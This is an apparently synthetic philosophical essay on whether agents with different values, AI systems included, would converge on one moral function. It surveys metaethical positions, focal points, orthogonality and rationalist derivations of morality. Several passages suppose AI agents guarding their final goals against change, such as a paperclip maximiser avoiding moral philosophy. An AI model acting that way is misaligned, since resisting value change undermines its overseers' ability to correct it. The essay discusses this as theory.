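# A universal moral function as a focal point for agents with different values

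## What it would mean for all agents to share one account of the good

A moral function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. For someone with such a rule, doing the most good means making this number as large as possible. In the best-known example, total utilitarianism, the number is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. Other moral views would also count things such as beauty or equality.

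Philosophers have mostly argued about which moral function is correct. A different question is whether all rational agents, whatever they originally cared about, would accept the same function, or at least agree to maximise it. An agent here is anything that makes choices in pursuit of ends, such as a person, a government, an alien civilisation or an AI system.

A universal moral function is attractive partly for a practical reason, which is that agents with a common aim don't waste effort blocking each other. It would also help justify their actions. Someone who tries to improve the world according to their own values faces the objection that those values are only theirs, a product of their upbringing and their century. A function acceptable to every agent would answer that objection. The stakes may also grow with time. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research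 organisation that studies the long-term future, describes two moral views that agree on curing easy diseases first and ending extreme poverty next. The two views may later run out of shared priorities and reach a point where pursuing a near-best future on one view rules out a near-best future on the other.

### Utility functions and their units

The mathematics comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. It gives each outcome O a number U(O), its utility, and scores an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through a case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a doctor, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, B or C. Drug A will relieve the complaint without curing it. One of B and C will cure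 it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure has utility 100, partial relief 90 and death −100. Then B and C each score 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A scores 90. Jill should therefore prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would work better.

A utility function, in this sense, is a set of numbers that represents one agent's preferences, including preferences over gambles. Theorists don't measure these numbers directly, but prove that if an agent's choices among gambles are consistent in certain ways, some set of utilities reproduces them. The proof does not fix the zero point or the unit. If we double every number in Jill's case and add 50, a cure has utility 250, relief 230 and death −150. Drug A then scores 230 and the others 50 each. The ranking of these and all other gambles over those outcomes stays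 the same, much as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit leaves the warmer day warmer.

The arbitrary units of a utility function don't affect the choices of a single agent, but they matter when two agents' utilities are added together. Suppose one society values paperclips for their own sake and another values staples in the same way. A tonne of wire makes one million paperclips or three million staples, and an outsider proposes to maximise the sum of the two societies' utilities. If each item adds one unit to the utility of the society that values it, all the wire should become staples. But counting ten units per paperclip would represent the paperclip society's preferences equally well, and then all the wire should become paperclips. The sum is meaningless until someone sets an exchange rate between the two scales, and neither utility function contains one.

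A moral function measures goodness, while a utility function only records preferences, so the two can differ even in an agent who cares only about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a total utilitarian's utility function could be any increasing function of total welfare. A cautious utilitarian might assign less than twice the utility to a world with twice the welfare, and so turn down some gambles that a bolder one would take.

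A moral function assumes that a single number can represent how good each outcome is. Kantian ethics instead sorts acts by whether they satisfy or violate the categorical imperative (roughly, the demand to act only on principles that one could will everyone to follow), and it doesn't include claims such as "murder is ten times as wrong as lying". Many moral philosophers also think that some values are incomparable, or only imperfectly comparable. If they are right, a single number per outcome misdescribes the good, and the search for a shared function faces a problem even when agents agree on what is valuable.

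### Moral uncertainty

A single person can also be torn between conflicting accounts of the good. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* gives the example of Jane, who is undecided between two theories about where to donate her fortune. Under one, she should fund deworming pills for distant children, and under the other, she should support local soup kitchens. She could know exactly how many children each dollar treats and still not know which theory to follow.

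Jane might follow the theory she finds most probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this looks reckless: a person who is 49% confident that some animal species has moral standing would then massively harm its members for a very slight human benefit. The obvious alternative is to weight each theory's verdict by its probability and by how strongly the theory favours the act, a quantity philosophers call choiceworthiness. But that puts her in the position of the outsider with the wire, because her theories have no common unit.

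### Focal points

People can also arrive at one answer without combining anything. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling discussed two people who must meet in New York but have not agreed on a place or time and cannot communicate. Each wants only to be where the other is. According to the American Economic Association, many of Schelling's students chose to meet under the clock at Grand Central Station at noon. A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people pick when they must match each other's choice without communicating, because it stands out to all of them.

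Which answer stands out depends on who is choosing. In an interview with Steelman (2005), in *Thomas Schelling*, Schelling recalled that a large share of the first answers came from Yale students in the 1950s. Most students in New England then attended men's or women's colleges, so couples met in New York, and their trains all went to Grand Central. When Schelling asked later students the same question, they almost never named the clock.

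The puzzle came from a drive across America with two college friends, during which the three lost each other in San Antonio. They spent an afternoon thinking, separately and in silence, about where to meet if it happened again in another city. Around the campfire they found that all three had chosen the main post office. They had looked for a place that every city has exactly one of, that any police officer could direct them to, and that public transport reaches. The town hall and the main police station also met those criteria, but the three chose the post office because each of them was already collecting letters from home there. Quite general reasoning produced a shortlist, and a shared habit decided between the options. This is a reason for caution about whether agents with no shared habits could find a focal point in ethics.

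Matching also works far better with common knowledge, which means that everyone knows they are all trying to match, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2026) compares two ways of being cut off from a friend in Paris. If you have lost your phone, your friend may think you have received directions and be waiting somewhere you would never guess. If the whole city's network is down, and each of you knows that the other knows this, you can go to the Eiffel Tower at noon with much more confidence.

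### Four things that agreement could mean

The paperclip and staple societies would probably share some rules before they ever met. Both do well to forbid theft and to send resources where they add most to output, because doing so helps a society make more of either product. Their agreement resembles moral agreement but is only about means. Forethought finds the same pattern among actual people. Those who think a good life consists in pleasure and those who think it consists in getting what one wants both favour physical health, though neither view treats health as good in itself. As technology lets each side pursue its own ideal more exactly, the lives they recommend will become less alike. The claim that all agents would share one account of the good has to mean more than agreement about means, and it could mean four things.

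The two societies might come to believe the same moral view. Suppose philosophers in both conclude that only the happiness of conscious beings matters and that stationery is worth making only so far as it serves that end. The paperclip society could accept the argument and still keep making paperclips as before, just as many people come to believe they ought to give more to charity and then don't.

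They might instead come to want the same things. Then the factories in both places do change, and the societies have nothing left to bargain over. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* observes that if everyone's values fully converged, people would spend all their resources on the shared values without any need for trade. Shared wants do not require shared moral beliefs, since a similar evolutionary history could produce them in creatures that have never had a moral thought. But they must be wants for the same outcome. Two societies that each want "our own people to eat" will still fight in a famine, because each wants different people fed.

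Agents can make a deal without changing what they want. The paperclip society still cares only about paperclips and the staple society only about staples, but both agree to maximise a single compromise function built from their two utility functions. Suppose the paperclip society's mines yield a stiff wire that makes good staples but poor paperclips, and the staple society's mines yield a wire that makes good paperclips but poor staples. If they work separately, both do badly. If they maximise a function that gives reasonable weight to both products, they send each wire to the factory it suits, and each society gets more of what it wants than it could have made alone. Each supports the function only for that reason. The two societies still have to agree on how many staples count for as much as one paperclip.

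Or the agents might only name the same answer. If two societies are asked separately whether stealing is good or bad, and it is common knowledge that both are trying to match, both will very likely reply "bad". If they are asked which object is most worth making, the paperclip society has a reason not to reply "paperclips", because it cannot expect strangers to think of them. It can play this game without changing its beliefs or wants. Critch uses the term "Schelling-good" for verdicts that a very wide range of agents would reach in such games, and stresses that calling something Schelling-good is not the same as calling it good.

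Societies that want the same things trivially share one function to maximise. Apart from this case, none of these kinds of agreement guarantees another, although one may lead to another. For example, after some generations under a compromise function, children in the paperclip society might grow up caring a little about staples for their own sake.

### Valuing and cooperating

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory and ethics, separates what one should value from what one should do in order to cooperate. Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists positions on whether there are facts about what everyone should value. In one of them, most intelligent beings share similar preferences because there are facts about which preferences one should have, and the species that build great civilisations tend to discover them. Dai adds that this does not cover beings who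 merge their preferences through a "grand acausal bargain", in which agents who cannot affect one another each work out what the others would agree to. Such beings might all end up acting on one function in order to cooperate, without relying on any fact about what is worth valuing.

From outside, it is hard to tell whether an agent holds a value or only acts on it as part of a bargain. Two powerful AI systems might each be able to occupy a great many star systems but leave them alone. One does so because it cares about the alien civilisations that occupation would prevent from arising. The other is indifferent to aliens but has concluded that other powerful agents, perhaps much older ones, reward restraint, so it keeps its side of the bargain. Their behaviour would differ only if circumstances changed. For example, if both became convinced that nobody would ever reward restraint, the indifferent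 one would start to build there.

Human morality can be read in the same two ways. Purely self-interested players can come to cooperate if they meet repeatedly with no known last round, because each can punish a cheat the next time. People repaid favours and kept truces long before anyone had a theory of why doing so benefited them. Self-interest may therefore still help explain the United Nations convention against genocide, even though the delegates who adopted it in December 1948 were not applying the prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of the temptation to cheat, which dates only from 1950.

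It matters which reading is correct, because a bargain gives weight to parties who have something to offer or withhold. Forethought points out that groups subject to discrimination and cruelty won much of their progress by speaking for themselves, through persuasion, protest and strikes, but that chickens, of which humans slaughter some 200 million a day, cannot. A compromise function counts chickens only if one of the bargainers already cares about them or expects to gain by pretending to, whereas an agent that values their welfare counts them regardless.

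The three questions are whether any route leads every agent to a single function, what must be true of morality for it to do so, and how the resulting function could be wrong. Agreement in belief seems to need moral truths that any careful reasoner could find, or at least a view on which all agents' reflection converges. A compromise needs neither, so long as the parties gain from it and accept its terms. Each route can also go wrong in a different way. A shared belief can be false, a compromise can neglect whoever was absent from the bargaining, and agents can settle on a focal answer merely because it was easy to guess. Anyone who tried to act on such a function now would have only an approximation of it, and might be maximising a number that leaves out something the real function counts.

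## What must be true of morality for agents to converge

Whether agents with different starting points would come to value the same things depends partly on what morality is. Metaethics asks what moral claims are about and whether any of them are true. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, and anti-realists deny this. Realism is only loosely tied to convergence, and anti-realism to its absence, as a finer list of positions helps to show.

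### Six positions on what there is to discover

Dai's *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* lists six positions that Dai considers plausible, ordered roughly from the one on which there are the most facts about value to the one on which there are the fewest.

The most ambitious position is that there are facts about what everyone should value and that successful civilisations tend to discover them. Dai labels this position realist and internalist. Humans, aliens and most machines would then end up with similar values. A paperclip maximiser, an agent whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, might still arise now and then, but Dai supposes that such agents would stay marginal or that more sophisticated minds would take them over.

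On the position that Dai labels realist and externalist, the same facts exist but only part of each mind responds to them. Someone may become convinced that distant strangers matter as much as their own children and still favour their children. When such beings settle their values, or build machines to act for them, the resulting values are a compromise between the part of the mind that grasps morality and the other parts. Humans and aliens would therefore share moral values but differ in their other values.

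On Dai's relativist position, there are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn a muddle of emotions, drives and intuitions into consistent preferences. Suppose Ana prefers a career in music to one in medicine, medicine to law, and law to music. No utility function fits her preferences, because music would need a higher number than itself. She must change at least one of them, and on this position there is a correct way to decide which. Dai finds this plausible because it would be strange if there were facts about what is rational but none about how to become rational. An alien with different drives could follow the correct method without error and finish with different values. Two humans might end up with similar values, and a machine that began with a utility function would presumably keep it, since its preferences would already be consistent.

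For the subjectivist there is no correct method either. Ana thinks about what she wants until she makes up her mind. But she would reach the same answer however she went about it, so she can reasonably call the result her real values. This doesn't show whether anyone else would reach the same answer. Sharon Street's constructivism, on which an agent's reasons follow from the values it already holds, is close to this view.

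Dai reserves the label "moral anti-realist" for the possibility that reflection does not converge even for one person. Two exact copies of Ana might end up with different values because only one had coffee before starting, or because they encountered the arguments in a different order. We would then have little reason to expect Ana and an alien to agree. Agents whose preferences are already consistent could still call their utility functions their real values.

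Finally, there may be no normative facts at all, including facts about rationality. Perhaps no decision theory (a general rule for choosing between options) beats every other in every situation, and nobody can say which is best overall. In that case, "all rational agents" does not refer to a definite group, and whether they would converge has no definite answer.

So only the two realist positions predict that aliens would share human values because those values are correct. Under the other four, agents would converge only if they already happened to resemble each other.

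### Moral facts without convergence, and convergence without moral facts

Realism doesn't guarantee convergence, because moral facts could exist that few minds ever find. A theorem is true even if nobody proves it, and moral truths might be at least as hard to discover. Minds might also find the facts and not care about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), no realist has to think that moral facts would motivate everyone who grasped them, regardless of their psychology. Peter Railton, for example, holds that what is good for someone is what they would want if fully informed, and that morality concerns what is good for everyone from an impartial point of view. Two agents could agree on all of that even if one of them had no interest in the impartial point of view.

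Agents could also converge without any moral facts. Bostrom observes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligent aliens would be products of evolution, so it would not be very surprising if they cared about food, injury and offspring, or if a social species resented free-riders. This overlap would come from natural selection and would not be evidence that the shared values are true. It also might not extend to machines, since an artificial mind need not care about any of these things for their own sake.

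Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, defends a view on which moral claims can be true without universal agreement. In *The Meaning of Right* (2008), the word "right" stands for an enormous fixed computation that nobody can write down. It includes whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else, along with the arguments that would change the speaker's mind. Similarly, it is true that 17 objects leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and people can get this wrong, even though no object is labelled with the remainder. Because the computation is fixed, a pill that made Yudkowsky want to kill people would not make killing right. A paperclip maximiser could presumably run the same computation, conclude that saving a child is "right", and still choose to make paperclips.

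Dai classifies this view as relativist, or perhaps subjectivist, because Dai reserves the phrase "moral facts" for facts that most intelligent beings could discover and be moved by. A reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, accepts that classification given Dai's use of the phrase.

Yudkowsky hopes for more convergence among humans. If three people find a pie and argue about how to divide it, they will all think of giving each person a third, because human minds are built alike. This is a reason for optimism about easy cases, but it doesn't show much about hard ones, such as whether it is good to create additional happy people. Yudkowsky's account also needs human convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes a common objection to simple subjectivism. If Jane says that eating meat is wrong and means only that she disapproves, and Eric denies it and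 means only that he doesn't, both statements are true and they are not disagreeing. If Jane's computation and Eric's differed, Yudkowsky would face a version of the same problem, because each of them would mean something different by "right".

Lukas Gloor, who has written at length on metaethics, instead makes agreement the test of moral truth. Gloor (2020), in *Sequence on moral anti-realism*, would count realism as true if there were what Gloor calls One Compelling Axiology, an axiology being a theory of what is valuable. It would have to say precisely what is good or bad for an individual and what it means to do good for others from an impartial perspective. It would also have to settle which beings count and whether creating new ones is good in itself. The test is whether all philosophically inclined reasoners, after reflecting under ideal conditions, would find the question clear enough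 to answer and would come to largely the same conclusions. The conditions are generous, and include help from a well-intentioned superintelligent AI. (Gloor would also accept realism if there were irreducible facts about what one ought to do, but doubts that the idea makes sense.)

One Compelling Axiology would be very close to a universal moral function, at least as a belief shared by all reasoners. It would belong with the realist positions on Dai's grid as far as belief is concerned, but it does not imply that reasoners would be motivated to act on it. In the comments on *Reminder*, a 2025 post arguing that morality is unsolved, Gloor tells Dai that if intelligent reasoners agreed on the altruistic answer, Gloor would call it a moral fact even if some of them had no interest in acting on it.

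Convergence might show only that the reasoners share the same subjective values. Gloor grants that this objection has force but thinks such agreement would still be surprising and important to know about. Gloor rejects the objection that even the best reasoners could miss a moral truth, because it is unclear what would make a claim true if everyone could be wrong about it under ideal conditions. Gloor doesn't expect the reasoners to agree, because several theories of well-being and of impartiality are coherent, attractive to intelligent people and incompatible with each other. Gloor calls morality "real but under-defined", meaning that some answers are clearly wrong but several others are defensible. If so, careful reasoners might agree on a partial ranking of outcomes, with needless torture near the bottom, but not on a single function that ranks every outcome.

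### From shared beliefs to shared wants

If all agents came to hold the same moral beliefs, whether they acted alike would depend on how moral judgement is connected to motivation. People are usually at least somewhat motivated to do what they judge right, and their motivation changes when their judgement does. Someone who decides that helping a stranger matters more than keeping a promise will ordinarily lose the urge to keep the promise and feel moved to help.

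Motivational internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something will necessarily be motivated to do it (Bromwich 2013). Externalists reply that moral judgements motivate only if the agent has some relevant desire (Finlay 2012, *Metaethics*). They point to amoralists, people who seem to make sincere moral judgements without being motivated to act on them. The usual examples are psychopaths and people with depression.

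Externalism would explain how the paperclip society could accept a moral argument and change nothing, since it might lack any desire to do what is right. If internalism is true, shared judgements bring at least some shared motivation, though it may not override other desires. Plato, as the philosopher J. L. Mackie read him, believed that knowledge of the Good would overrule every contrary inclination, which is why the philosopher-kings of the *Republic* could hold unchecked power. Shared belief would guarantee shared action only if something like Plato's view were true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject the idea that moral understanding produces overriding motivation. Weaker internalism fits Dai's picture of a moral core that competes with everything else an agent wants. A reply to Dai, apparently by Yudkowsky, calls the "externalist"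 position on the list a weak form of internalism, since the minds it describes are partly moved by the moral facts they discover.

Internalism also makes convergence of belief harder to achieve. A paperclip maximiser might be able to state and defend every moral truth, yet remain unmoved. An internalist will deny that it really judges anything to be right. Everyone who shares a moral judgement then shares some of the motivation, but only because unmoved agents don't count as sharing it. Internalism makes it no clearer whether such an agent could ever come to care.

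The answer depends partly on whether beliefs can motivate without a separate desire. According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, they can't. An agent with no suitable desire could then study ethics forever and stay indifferent. Humeans argue that if beliefs were enough, people with the same beliefs should be motivated in the same way. Their opponents think that believing an act is right can itself motivate someone, or can produce the desire that does. On their view, an agent that knows the moral facts and remains unmotivated has failed to understand something.

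For machines, a prior question is when a system has moral views of its own. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, proposes three conditions: the system can derive moral principles instead of just applying those its designers supplied, it intends to act on them, and it revises them when it finds inconsistencies. Deriving a principle and intending to follow it are separate capacities, so a machine could have one without the other. Lu also warns that theories made for human moral talk may need substantial revision before they apply to such systems.

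### Intelligence and final goals

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom formulates it, is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

Whether intelligent agents would converge on morality depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. But the man could be brilliant at arranging for all his dental work to happen on Tuesdays, and he would then be highly intelligent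 in Bostrom's sense.

With intelligence defined so narrowly, the thesis is compatible with moral realism. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is motivated to act on them, a very good planner might lack a faculty needed to fully understand them. The thesis also doesn't depend on the Humean theory of motivation. Even if beliefs alone can motivate, an agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh that motivation.

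Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, concedes in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs five years to check whether it has met its goal can't function. Armstrong therefore argues that highly intelligent agents can have almost any goal that is not too complex and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. His main argument is that anyone who denies this must accept the strong claim that there is some goal no efficient system could pursue, so that even a society with huge resources and a million years to build such a system would be bound to fail.

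Armstrong separates two ways of rejecting orthogonality for the superintelligences that humans might build. Incompleteness is the claim that they could not have some goals, and convergence is the claim that they would all end up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence is much harder to defend. Designers usually want their system to keep the goal they gave it, so the system would have to drift towards one of those few goals even when its makers foresaw the drift and did everything they could to stop it. Armstrong also suspects that the wording makes convergence sound more plausible than it is, since "all rational beings would follow the same morality" seems reasonable but "all super-efficient algorithms would accomplish the same task" seems absurd.

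*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* defends the realist side by arguing that an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus and know that there cannot be married bachelors. If it can discover mathematical and logical facts, which are not facts about the physical world, it could discover moral facts too. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks a paperclip maximiser must be ignorant of ethics. But calculus helps with making paperclips, so the machine has a reason to learn and use it. Moral facts would change what the machine does only if it already cared about them or if knowing them could make it care, and the comparison with mathematics gives no reason to expect either.

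The orthogonality thesis is therefore mainly about what agents want. It leaves open whether intelligent agents would hold the same moral beliefs, since a maximiser could know what is moral without being motivated by it. The thesis is also about what is possible, not what is likely, so it is compatible with nearly all actual civilisations sharing their values.

Bostrom gives a reason to think that differences in wants would last. An agent will usually achieve more of what it now wants if it goes on wanting it, so it has a reason to protect its final goals from change. For example, a paperclip maximiser would have a reason to avoid studying moral philosophy if it expected this to make it care about something else. But Bostrom also notes that an agent might lose good deals because partners don't trust it, and might therefore make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change.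 Two agents with unrelated goals could then come to share a goal without either having learned any moral truth.

### Disagreement as evidence

Humans disagree a great deal about morality, and some philosophers take this as evidence that there are no moral facts. The best-known version of this argument is Mackie's argument from relativity, which starts from the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and groups within a society. Mackie does not claim that disagreement alone refutes realism, because scientists disagree too. But scientists disagree because they are guessing at explanations from inadequate evidence, while he thinks moral codes vary because people come to approve of the way of life they already lead. For example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. If he is right, moral facts play no part in explaining why moral codes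 vary.

Realists answer that much moral disagreement has ordinary causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several. People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about its effects. Self-interest makes people resist views that condemn what they want to do, which may be why ethics is more contentious than chemistry. Some people are biased, lack imagination or have never thought systematically about their principles. Some disputes may be only apparent. Two societies might judge polygamy differently because they apply the same basic principle to different conditions. Parfit added that secular moral reasoning is too young for us to conclude that it won't converge.

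Realists would be most troubled by disagreements that would survive under ideal conditions. One candidate comes from the psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett, who studied why certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. They attribute the difference to a culture of honour that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many settlers in the South descended from herders, in Scotland for example, for whom a reputation for violent retaliation helped to deter cattle thieves. John Doris and colleagues argue that neither side seems to be mistaken about any non-moral fact. They admit that the case is tentative, since Southerners and Northerners might agree if both examined their views systematically. The history does look like what Mackie described, since the moral attitude grew out of a way of life and then outlasted it. But philosophers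 don't agree on what counts as a distortion. They dispute, for instance, whether emotion distorts moral judgement or informs it, and until they settle such questions they can't say how much disagreement would survive.

Disagreement is a fairly weak argument against realism. Enoch concludes in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism* that disagreement itself has almost no weight, because the serious objections associated with it don't depend on it. But the realist's replies do less to support convergence than to defend realism. If self-interest and bias have hidden the moral facts from most people for most of history, they could go on hiding them, and alien minds may have distortions of their own. Agreement among humans would also be weak evidence about agents in general, because shared biology could explain it. Lasting disagreement among careful humans would be stronger evidence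 against convergence, because humans should find it easier to agree with each other than with aliens. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of Forethought doubt that even human reflection would converge.

### An unsettled question

None of the six positions has won general acceptance. Dai emphasizes this in *Metaethics and Metaphilosophy as AI Alignment's Central Philosophical Problems*, a draft posted in October 2025 as a comment on *Reminder*. Dai complains that people who are properly cautious about other parts of philosophy announce a metaethical position and then build on it. Someone might reason that anti-realism is true, that people therefore can't be wrong about their own values, and that giving them more power is therefore safe. Dai doubts that conclusion because human values can drift in strange directions when people compete for moral status. In China, for example, filial piety grew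 increasingly demanding, until admirers treated someone who cut off some of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent as a model.

Gloor objects that permanent open-mindedness is not neutral either, because reasoning can't reach a conclusion without starting from some assumptions about what counts as a good argument. Dai asks in reply why anyone should fix those assumptions now, when better tools for exploring their consequences may come later, and whether Gloor would have advised people a thousand years ago to fix theirs. Dai's caution seems right for irreversible decisions, but someone who has to act this year has to rely on some assumptions. Dai thinks agreement on values would take a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how to reason about philosophical questions, and the resulting method would have to convince everyone.

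Another comment in the same discussion lists four conditions for a sufficiently intelligent AI to be safe simply because it discovers morality: there must be moral truths, the AI must find them, it must be motivated by them, and they must require it to preserve human life. If each condition had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24%. Convergence on a moral function doesn't require the fourth condition, but the first three must hold for every agent.

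In the table below, "agreed action" means that the parties act on a common function, either because they want the same thing or because they have made a deal. A deal remains possible in every row.

| Position | Shared moral beliefs | Shared wants | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist and internalist | Yes, among most advanced minds | Largely | Yes, with little left to bargain over |
| Realist and externalist | Yes, among most advanced minds | A moral core, with other aims differing | Yes on the core, by bargaining on the rest |
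| Relativist | At most about how to form preferences | Only if agents start with similar drives | By bargaining |
| Subjectivist | No reason to expect them | Only if agents are alike | By bargaining |
| Moral anti-realist | No, and one person could end up with any of several views | By chance | By bargaining, once values have settled |
| Normative anti-realist | No, not even about rationality | By chance | Possible, but with no correct way to bargain |
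| Fixed computation, as in *The Meaning of Right* | Possible for any mind that runs the computation | Hoped for among humans only | By bargaining with other minds |
| One Compelling Axiology, as Gloor defines it | Yes, after ideal reflection | Only among agents who want to do good for others | By bargaining with the rest |

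## Arguments that rationality commits every agent to the same ends

Some philosophers try to derive a common morality without first settling whether there are moral facts. They start from something agents already do, such as pursuing purposes or using the word "ought", and argue that doing it commits those agents to morality. If one of these arguments works, a paperclip maximiser that ignores everyone else's interests is making a mistake by its own standards.

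### What every agent needs

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth made an argument of this kind in *Reason and Morality* (1978). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he held that successful action in general depends on freedom and well-being, so every agent must claim a right to them and grant the same right to everyone else. Gewirth thought that if Nadia, for example, wants to open a bakery, consistency commits her to each of the following steps.

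1. She is acting in order to open a bakery, so she regards opening it as good by whatever standard led her to choose it. The standard need not be moral.
2. She can't pursue this or any other purpose without freedom and well-being, so she must regard them as necessary goods.
3. She must therefore accept that she must have freedom and well-being.
4. She must then hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which amounts to claiming a right to them.
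5. Her ground for claiming this right is simply that she is an agent with purposes.
6. She must therefore accept that all other agents with purposes have the same right.

As Gewirth explains in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, the right in step 4 is only prudential, because Nadia claims it for the sake of her own purposes. It becomes a moral right at step 6, where she has to uphold other people's interests as well as her own.

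Teaching notes from Pomona College (2021) reconstruct the arguments for steps 4 and 5. If Nadia denied step 4, she would be permitting others to interfere with her, and so accepting that she might lack freedom and well-being. But at step 3 she accepted that she must have them. For step 5, if she said that she had the right only because she is American, she would have to accept that without her citizenship she would have no right to freedom and well-being, although she would need them just as much.

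Critics have mostly attacked the move from prudential to moral rights, as Bauhn notes in *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024). The "ought" in step 4 is ambiguous. Nadia might mean only that her plans require other people to leave her alone. Step 6 then commits her to accepting that other people's plans require her to leave them alone. She can accept this and still interfere, just as a chess player can know that her opponent needs to keep his king safe and still attack it. Alternatively, she might mean that other people have a reason to leave her alone whatever they want. Equal rights would then follow, but nothing in the first three steps forces her to claim this. She can try to secure the freedom she needs with locks and lawyers, without supposing that anyone else has a reason to respect it.

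Bauhn defends Gewirth by arguing that prudence requires an agent to identify with the role of an agent in general, and that doing so gives the agent reasons both to claim the rights and to grant them to everyone. The argument is most plausible for people, whose purposes change over a lifetime. If Nadia gives up baking, she will still need her freedom. An agent that will only ever want paperclips has less reason to identify with the role of an agent in general.

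If the argument worked, it would give every agent the same constraints. Gewirth's conclusion, the Principle of Generic Consistency, requires agents to respect the freedom and well-being of those they affect as well as their own. The paperclip and staple societies could both obey it and still disagree about what to do with the wire. The principle is also hard to turn into a moral function. If we gave each violation of a right a large negative number, the function would require Nadia to violate one person's rights whenever that prevented two similar violations by others. A duty to respect the rights of the people one acts on doesn't obviously allow that.

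### The logic of "ought"

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the British philosopher R. M. Hare argued that anyone who uses moral words consistently, and knows enough about other people, will arrive at preference utilitarianism. On this view, the best outcome is the one that maximises the overall satisfaction of everyone's preferences, with stronger preferences counting for more.

Hare's first two premises are about what the moral "ought" means. The first is that it is prescriptive, so someone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something thereby accepts an instruction to do it. The second is that it is universalisable, so a judgement about one case commits the speaker to the same judgement about any case that differs only in who occupies which position. Hare's third premise is that to know fully what it is like for another person to want something, one must come to want, equally strongly,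 that it should happen if one were in that person's place.

Suppose a driver wants to park where someone has left a bicycle, and the bicycle's owner mildly prefers that it stay there. If the driver judges "I ought to move it", universalisability commits them to accepting that it should be moved even in the case where they are the owner. By the third premise, a fully informed driver also has the owner's preference about that case. The driver now has two preferences, perhaps one of strength 5 for moving the bicycle and one of strength 2 against. They can weigh these as they would any two desires of their own, and conclude that the bicycle should be moved. If the owner's preference had strength 9, they would conclude that the bicycle should stay. If more people are affected, the driver acquires one such preference for each of them and adds up the strengths.

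This would yield a moral function in the full sense. It would even supply the missing exchange rate between paperclips and staples, because a single mind would hold both societies' preferences and could compare them as its own. (The economist John Harsanyi reached a similar sum from assumptions about rational choice under risk.)

Critics attack the third premise in particular. A person can know how strongly they would want something in another position without now wanting to get it if they were in that position. Someone may know that they would crave heroin intensely if they were addicted to it, and still hope that nobody would give them any. Without this premise, the driver can understand the owner perfectly and still have only one preference about the bicycle.

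Hare also conceded that an agent can escape the argument by making no moral judgements at all. He thought most people have prudential reasons not to live that way, but those reasons depend on what human life is like, and a paperclip maximiser could make even very long-term plans without needing the moral "ought".

### Norms that come with agency

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard looks for moral norms in action itself, because an agent can give up moral language but can't stop acting and still be an agent. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, explains the idea with Korsgaard's example of a house. A house exists to provide shelter, so something with no roof or walls is not a house, and a house with a leaking roof is a bad one. Korsgaard thinks agency has standards of the same kind, and philosophers call this approach constitutivism.

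Korsgaard argues that to act is to make oneself the cause of something. That requires taking effective means to one's ends, which is what Kant's hypothetical imperative demands. The cause must also be the agent as a whole, not just its strongest desire, so the agent must stand back from its desires and choose which to act on. She claims that nobody can choose for a reason that applies to only one case. The agent must therefore choose according to principles it can will as universal laws, as the categorical imperative requires.

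Many people accept the first requirement but doubt the second. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) replies that the two have the same standing. An instruction to exercise applies only to people who want to be healthy or have some similar end, but the rule of taking the means to one's ends applies to every rational being, whatever its ends. She would say that a paperclip maximiser that relies on this rule already accepts one norm simply by acting.

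Even so, a reason can be general without being moral. A member of the Mafia who extorts money from one shopkeeper because it pays must accept that the same reason applies to the next shopkeeper. Perhaps he must also accept that rival gangs have the same reason to extort money from the shops he protects. But he can accept all this without counting a shopkeeper's fear as a reason to stop.

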